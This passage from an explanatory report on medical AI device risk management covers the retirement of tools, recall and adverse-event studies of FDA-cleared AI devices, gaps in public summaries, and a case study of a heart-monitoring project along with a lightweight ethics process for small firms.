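In IMDRF's last step, sunsetting, the maker ends sales, support and maintenance of the device in a controlled way. It might do so because a better product exists, because a supplier no longer maintains an underlying model, or because the maker can't reduce a risk that monitoring has revealed. The maker should tell users the date, the reasons and the alternatives in good time, and shut down the components gradually to avoid losing data or interrupting care.

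Hospitals can also retire tools on their own initiative. By the time Sendak and colleagues wrote their summary, a committee at the University of Wisconsin's health system had overseen ten deployments, two retirements and one decision not to deploy. Such a committee has less of a stake in keeping a tool than the clinicians who asked for it or the company that sells it.

The law may force some retirements. Systems already on the market have a grace period, but the European Union requires providers and deployers of systems intended for public authorities to comply by 2 August 2030. If publicly run hospitals count as public authorities, the makers of older tools for these hospitals will have to make them comply by then or withdraw them.

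Retiring a tool creates its own hazards, which belong in the risk management file. Doctors who have relied on the skin-lesion tool for five years may be somewhat out of practice at judging moles without it. They may refer more patients at first, so the dermatology clinic needs a warning. A practice might also keep using an old copy on a phone after the maker has stopped monitoring it. To prevent this, the maker could build in a way to disable the tool remotely, provided it also protects this function against attackers and accidental use.

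The maker remains responsible for the tool's past results after it is no longer in use. A melanoma that the tool missed in its final week may not be diagnosed for a year or more, and the patient's doctor will want to know what happened. IMDRF recommends keeping a record of the retirement and, within the limits of privacy law, the data that investigators and regulators may need. For the skin-lesion tool, this means someone must still be able to find the photograph, the tool's answer and the model version that produced it after the team that built the tool has moved on.

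## Evidence on whether the process catches risks

No known study has directly tested phase-by-phase risk management by comparing teams that use it with similar teams that don't and counting the patients their products harm. Researchers have instead studied product recalls, reports of injuries and malfunctions, regulators' published documents, and a few development projects.

### What a direct test would need

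Injury rates are hard to compare because injuries are rare. Suppose an ordinary skin-lesion tool harms two patients a year through late diagnosis, and a tool from a team that manages risk in every phase harms one. Researchers would have to follow about 24 tools in each group for a year to have an 80% chance of detecting the difference. This assumes that the tools are otherwise alike and that every injury is discovered. Teams for the comparison group would also be hard to find, because the law already requires device makers to manage risks.

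An experiment could avoid both problems. Researchers could give 20 teams the same archive of photographs of moles and hide faults in it, such as duplicate images, wrong labels, and rulers that appear mostly beside melanomas. Half the teams would look for risks in every phase, and the other half only before release. The results would show which group caught more faults, and how early, but not whether patients came to less harm.

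The closest evidence so far comes from the English study of two antibiotics, in which teams using failure mode and effects analysis had listed the type of failure behind only 13 of 22 reported incidents. That study had no comparison group and did not involve AI. The tests of MISRO used generated problems and involved no teams.

### Recalls and missing clinical studies

In the United States, a recall means that a manufacturer corrects or removes a product that violates FDA rules. The correction can be as small as a software update. For *Early Recalls and Clinical Validation Gaps in Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (2025), Lee, Kramer and colleagues looked up 950 AI devices in the FDA's recall database in November 2024. Manufacturers had recalled 60 of them (6.3%), some more than once, for a total of 182 recalls. A US health department spokesperson told Healthcare Brew (2025)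 that the agency was "not able to confirm" the study's numbers. But the database is public, and two other teams working with FDA data found similar shares, 4.8% and 5.8%.

Of the 182 recalls, 79 (43%) came within a year of clearance, about double the rate earlier research had reported for all devices cleared through the 510(k) procedure. This figure exaggerates the difference, because many AI devices are new, and a device cleared in 2024 can't yet have had a recall in its third year. Allowing for this, Lee and colleagues estimate that about 3.4% of devices had a first recall within one year and another 3.1% in the following two years combined, so recalls still come early, but the pattern is weaker than in the raw figure.

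Devices without any reported clinical validation had 2.8 times the odds of a recall compared with devices that had it (95% confidence interval 1.6 to 4.7), after adjustment for company type, year and medical specialty. For example, if manufacturers recalled 4% of the devices with reported validation, they would recall about 10% of the others.

A later study, *Clinical Evidence and FDA Recalls of Artificial Intelligence–Enabled Medical Devices* (Ren, Zheng and colleagues, 2026), followed 903 devices until August 2024 and found a weaker link between clinical studies and recalls. In the raw numbers, devices with a clinical study also did better.

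| Clinical performance study | Devices | Recalled |
|---|---|---|
| Yes | 505 | 13 (2.6%) |
| No | 218 | 17 (7.8%) |
| Not stated | 180 | 13 (7.2%) |

Ren and colleagues then adjusted for more than 30 other factors. For a typical radiology device that combines software with hardware, they estimated a 3.7% chance of a recall within a year with a clinical study and 4.9% without one. The risk was now about a third higher without a study, down from a threefold difference, and the uncertainty ranges overlapped almost completely. Devices whose documents don't say whether there was a study had 1.39 times the hazard of recall of devices with a study, but the plausible range was 0.84 to 3.52, so there may be no difference.

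Hardware probably explains part of the change. Manufacturers had recalled 12.1% of the devices that combine software with hardware, but only 2.1% of the software-only devices. They can recall a scanner with an AI feature for a faulty lock, which no clinical study of the AI would have revealed. The statistical method also matters, because Ren and colleagues chose one that pulls weak effects towards zero, which is sensible with only 43 recalled devices.

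### What manufacturers give as the cause

*Regulatory Insights From 27 Years of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning–Enabled Medical Device Recalls* (Chen, Teng and colleagues, 2025) compared the root causes of 162 recalls of AI devices with those of other recalls. Manufacturers attributed 42% of the AI recalls to software design and another 8% to device design. Software design accounted for only 7% of all recalls of 510(k) devices but 32% of recalls of software-related devices, so AI devices look much like other medical software in this respect.

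These figures support the case for early risk work, since a design fault begins before release. However, they can't show which phase of a machine learning project went wrong, because the FDA's list of root causes has no entry for training data, labels or drift. If the skin-lesion tool missed melanomas because its archive contained few photographs of dark skin, the manufacturer would probably have to call that "software design". In another 23% of the recalls, the company was still investigating the cause.

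Many recalls have little to do with a model's predictions. *Benefit-Risk Reporting for FDA-Cleared Artificial Intelligence−Enabled Medical Devices* (Lin, Jain and colleagues, 2025) lists the reasons for 113 recalls of 40 devices. A single device accounted for 27 of the recalls. One program could open another patient's scan during a comparison, some imaging systems produced flipped images, and one scanner was loud enough to risk damaging patients' hearing. Only a few recalls, such as one for low sensitivity that delayed diagnoses, involved errors that a better dataset might have prevented.

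It is also unclear how often users are at fault. Chen and colleagues found "use error" as the stated cause of only two of the 162 recalls. Ren and colleagues found that 12 of the 43 recalled devices had at some point prompted a report or safety notice about how people used them. Both can be true, because a manufacturer may receive a complaint about use and later recall the device for something else. A company may also prefer to describe a confusing screen as a user's mistake, or to attribute a user's mistake to the screen if it wants to fix the problem quickly.

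A low recall rate may reflect weak monitoring rather than good risk management, because a company that monitors its product closely will find more faults to correct. Publicly traded companies made 53% of the devices studied by Lee and colleagues but accounted for 92% of the recalls. Lee and colleagues suggest that investors may have pressed these companies to launch products too soon. Other possible explanations are that these companies sell more units, make more hardware or have larger departments looking for faults.

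### Why injury reports rarely identify the model

Manufacturers, importers and hospitals must report certain deaths, serious injuries and dangerous malfunctions to the FDA. The reports go into MAUDE, a public database that the agency designed for ordinary devices. *A general framework for governing marketed AI/ML medical devices* (Babic, Cohen and colleagues, 2025) found 943 reports from 2010 to 2023 that could be linked to AI devices. Two products, a system for identifying bacteria and a blood glucose monitor, accounted for 594 of them.

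The reports often contain little detail about what happened. None of the 943 gave the event's location, and about a third lacked its date. Two reports recorded deaths, both of people who used the glucose monitor. In one case the family said the death was unrelated, and in the other nothing indicated that the device was involved. Another report about the glucose monitor counted as a malfunction although the user had used expired test strips.

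In a more serious case, software that simulates blood flow to the heart gave a patient a negative result. The patient later developed chest pain and needed urgent treatment. The manufacturer blamed an analyst's mistake rather than the software, so Babic and colleagues consider "injury" the wrong label. For risk management, the error matters more than the label, because a manufacturer that relies on analysts should include their mistakes in its risk file.

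Even a complete report describes only one patient, but many faults in a model are visible only across a group. Babic and colleagues give the example of a model that assigns an 80% probability of disease to each of 100 patients, of whom 30 have it. The model is badly wrong, but a single healthy patient isn't enough to show this, because one in five such patients would be healthy even if the model were accurate. Similarly, if the skin-lesion tool's misses rose from 10 to 20 a year, each of the 20 reports would describe an error that the specification allows. Babic and colleagues propose that manufacturers also report quarterly on changes in their training data and in the conditions of use.

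The database also doesn't record how many times people used each device. A 2026 review, *From model failure to system harm*, found that 16% of 266 earlier reports on machine learning devices described actual harm, but it found no estimate in the literature of how often AI harms patients per use. Without usage counts, simple before-and-after comparisons are also unreliable. According to the Reuters report *As AI enters the operating room, reports arise of botched surgeries*, the FDA had received unconfirmed reports of seven malfunctions and one injury involving a surgical navigation system before its maker added machine learning in 2021. To judge whether later reports show that the AI made surgery more dangerous, researchers would need to know how many operations surgeons performed with each version and what went wrong in each case.

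Under-reporting may be a bigger problem than poor reporting. Hardian Health's *Is post-market surveillance of AI devices working?* identifies ten categories of stand-alone AI software, covering 244 authorised devices, with no adverse-event reports or recalls. The consultancy thinks it unlikely that these products are never used or never fail, and concludes that manufacturers and doctors don't report the failures. The count may not be exactly zero, since Babic and colleagues list two reports for one of the categories, software that prioritises urgent scans. But even two reports would be implausibly few if every missed diagnosis counted.

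Whether every missed diagnosis is reportable is open to interpretation. Hardian Health argues that a missed cancer should be, since it can lead to serious harm. Under the FDA's rules, though, a malfunction is a failure to perform as intended, and a tool with a specified sensitivity of 95% is expected to miss some cancers. A manufacturer that doesn't count these expected misses as malfunctions could monitor its product diligently and report none of them, even if the product missed 50 melanomas in five years.

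Companies that file many reports may be the careful ones. Hardian Health praises the makers of the blood-flow software for reviewing their results regularly and reporting possible false negatives themselves. A study that ranked manufacturers from fewest reports to most would put such companies near the bottom.

### What the public documents leave out

The FDA publishes a summary of the evidence for each device it authorises. Lin and colleagues checked the summaries of 691 AI devices that the agency had cleared by July 2023.

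| Information in the summary | Devices | Share |
|---|---|---|
| Study design | 368 | 53.3% |
| Results of a safety assessment | 195 | 28.2% |
| Number of test sites | 127 | 18.4% |
| Assessment of bias between patient groups | 60 | 8.7% |
| Potential risks to health | 42 | 6.1% |
| Demographic data on the people tested | 31 | 4.5% |
| Patient outcomes, such as survival | 3 | 0.4% |

Only one summary compared results by skin tone. Skin tone matters less for the radiology devices that make up most of the list, but a practice choosing between skin-lesion tools would want that comparison.

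After the FDA recommended more transparency in 2021, the share of summaries with a bias assessment rose from 2.5% to 19.3%, while the share with safety assessment results fell from 36.8% to 13.4%. It seems more likely that manufacturers changed what they chose to mention than that they became much better at checking for bias and much worse at checking for safety within a few years. The summaries are therefore probably a poor measure of the quality of risk management.

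The risk management file normally stays with the manufacturer and the reviewers. A company might have a thorough file but publish only a two-page summary, so a gap in the summary doesn't prove a gap in the work. In AuntMinnie's *Most FDA-cleared AI medical devices not tested on patient outcomes*, the researchers from another audit, *1,357 AI medical devices cleared, 3 actually tested on patient outcomes*, concede a similar point about the regulator, saying that missing public evidence "is not proof the FDA is asleep". Doctors and patients still have to rely on the public documents.

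Lin and colleagues did not count monitoring plans, and it would be difficult to check from public records whether manufacturers follow them. *Current challenges and the way forwards for regulatory databases of artificial intelligence* (Ong, Kale and colleagues, 2026) reviewed the databases of 20 regulators. Most did not mark which devices contain AI, and regulators typically kept approvals, recalls and adverse events in separate databases. Updates make it even harder to follow a product through its life. *From model failure to system harm* cites an analysis in which 44.9% of the radiology AI devices had received new software versions, so an old clinical study may describe a model no longer in use.

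### A heart-monitoring project that never reached patients

Unlike recall databases, studies of teams can show what happens before release. Haas and colleagues examined their own project, KardioInterakt, which ran in Germany from August 2022 to January 2026. The team wanted to monitor heart failure patients at home with a sensor patch and warn doctors when a patient was getting worse. In workshops, the researchers reviewed the project's records and sorted 39 signs of trouble, which they call symptoms, by phase.

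| Phase | Symptoms | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Business understanding | 4 | The schedule left too little time to develop medical hardware |
| Sensor development | 5 | The ethics application did not include contact with patients |
| Data understanding | 9 | Hospital records showed whether patients had deteriorated, but not exactly when |
| Data preparation | 5 | Clinicians had doubts about filling in missing values |
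| Modelling | 3 | Some doctors wanted percentages, others categories |
| Evaluation | 4 | The team had trouble getting access to clinicians and patients |
| Deployment | 6 | There were no established standards for introducing users to the system |
| Monitoring and maintenance | 3 | Retraining would need experts to label new data |

Of the 39 symptoms, 23 belong to the phases before modelling. The missing dates show how a problem can pass from one phase to the next. The team had chosen sudden worsening of heart failure as the event to predict but had not defined its timing precisely enough. When the patch was delayed, the team obtained routine data on 118 patients from a university hospital, but it could not get the dates from those records either. It eventually trained its models on synthetic data to show that the approach was technically feasible.

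This is good evidence that checking the data early can save trouble, but weaker evidence that most risks arise early. The system never went into clinical use, so few problems could appear in the last two phases. The researchers were also judging their own work with hindsight, and most of the 39 symptoms are threats to the project rather than to patients. The team's initial risk analysis covered wrong predictions, misuse and data protection, but the team still ran into the problem with the dates. Haas and colleagues recommend auditing the data before committing substantial resources. Such an audit would probably have revealed the problem sooner.

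### Small companies and the cost of the process

Many manufacturers have little experience to draw on. According to AuntMinnie's *Radiology dominates thirty years of FDA AI device approvals*, 67.8% of the 740 companies with an authorised AI device have only one. Such a company can't spread the cost of its procedures over several products or reuse an earlier risk file.

Nemteanu, Mancebo and colleagues (2026), in *Scalable Agile Framework for Execution in AI for Medical AI Ethics Policy*, designed SAFE-AI, a lighter process for small and medium-sized firms. Its four phases are discovery, assessment, development and monitoring. Developers write each ethical concern on a card and add it to the same task list as their programming work, with an owner and a time estimate. For a card about gender bias, for instance, they check the balance of the training data and compare the model's performance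 and outcomes such as referral rates between genders. Review is not required for work that can't affect anyone outside the company, and it starts again when a model is retrained.

Researchers and employees of one small company developed SAFE-AI over 20 weeks, with advice from clinicians and regulatory specialists. They have not yet tried it on a product. In the planned pilot, they will record the hours each phase takes, count the fairness measures that teams define, and ask staff for their opinions. The recorded hours would provide some of the data the field lacks on how much staff time such a process takes. But a team could define ten fairness measures and still release an unfair model. The researchers would learn more about safety if they also recorded how many faults the cards uncovered and how many an independent tester found afterwards.

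No known survey covers what the whole process costs device makers or how ready they are for it. The time estimates from the bank ING and Stanford's model audits come from other settings and don't show what a company would spend on the risk file for a skin-lesion tool.

### Does the process produce safety or paperwork?

Critics can argue that the process produces documents rather than safer products. The maker of the Therac-25 had a written safety analysis that didn't prevent the accidents, and a modern manufacturer could fill in every row of a risk table after finishing the product. Babic and colleagues raise a related concern that reports to the FDA may burden manufacturers unnecessarily because they reveal so little about AI. Describing known risks also leaves developers less time to look for unknown ones.

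Some records are themselves safety measures, such as a pass mark written down before the test, or the version records a manufacturer needs to call back patients affected by a faulty update. Hardian Health blames the lack of safety data partly on people who treat monitoring as an "optional administrative chore". It proposes more reporting, made easier by a button inside the software.

This reply works for records that somebody uses, but it doesn't justify the whole process. The failures researchers have documented since 2018 show that particular checks, such as a table of pneumonia rates by hospital, would have caught particular faults. But a legal duty to manage risks in every phase may not lead developers to make the right table, because they might produce 30 others and overlook that one.

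A manufacturer could gauge how useful its risk file is by counting the entries that led to a change. Suppose the skin-lesion file has 120 entries, of which 25 led to a new test, a different design or a clearer warning. The other 95 may still be useful, since some confirm that a danger is small. But if none of the 120 had led to a change, the team would have good reason to suspect it had only documented decisions it had already made.
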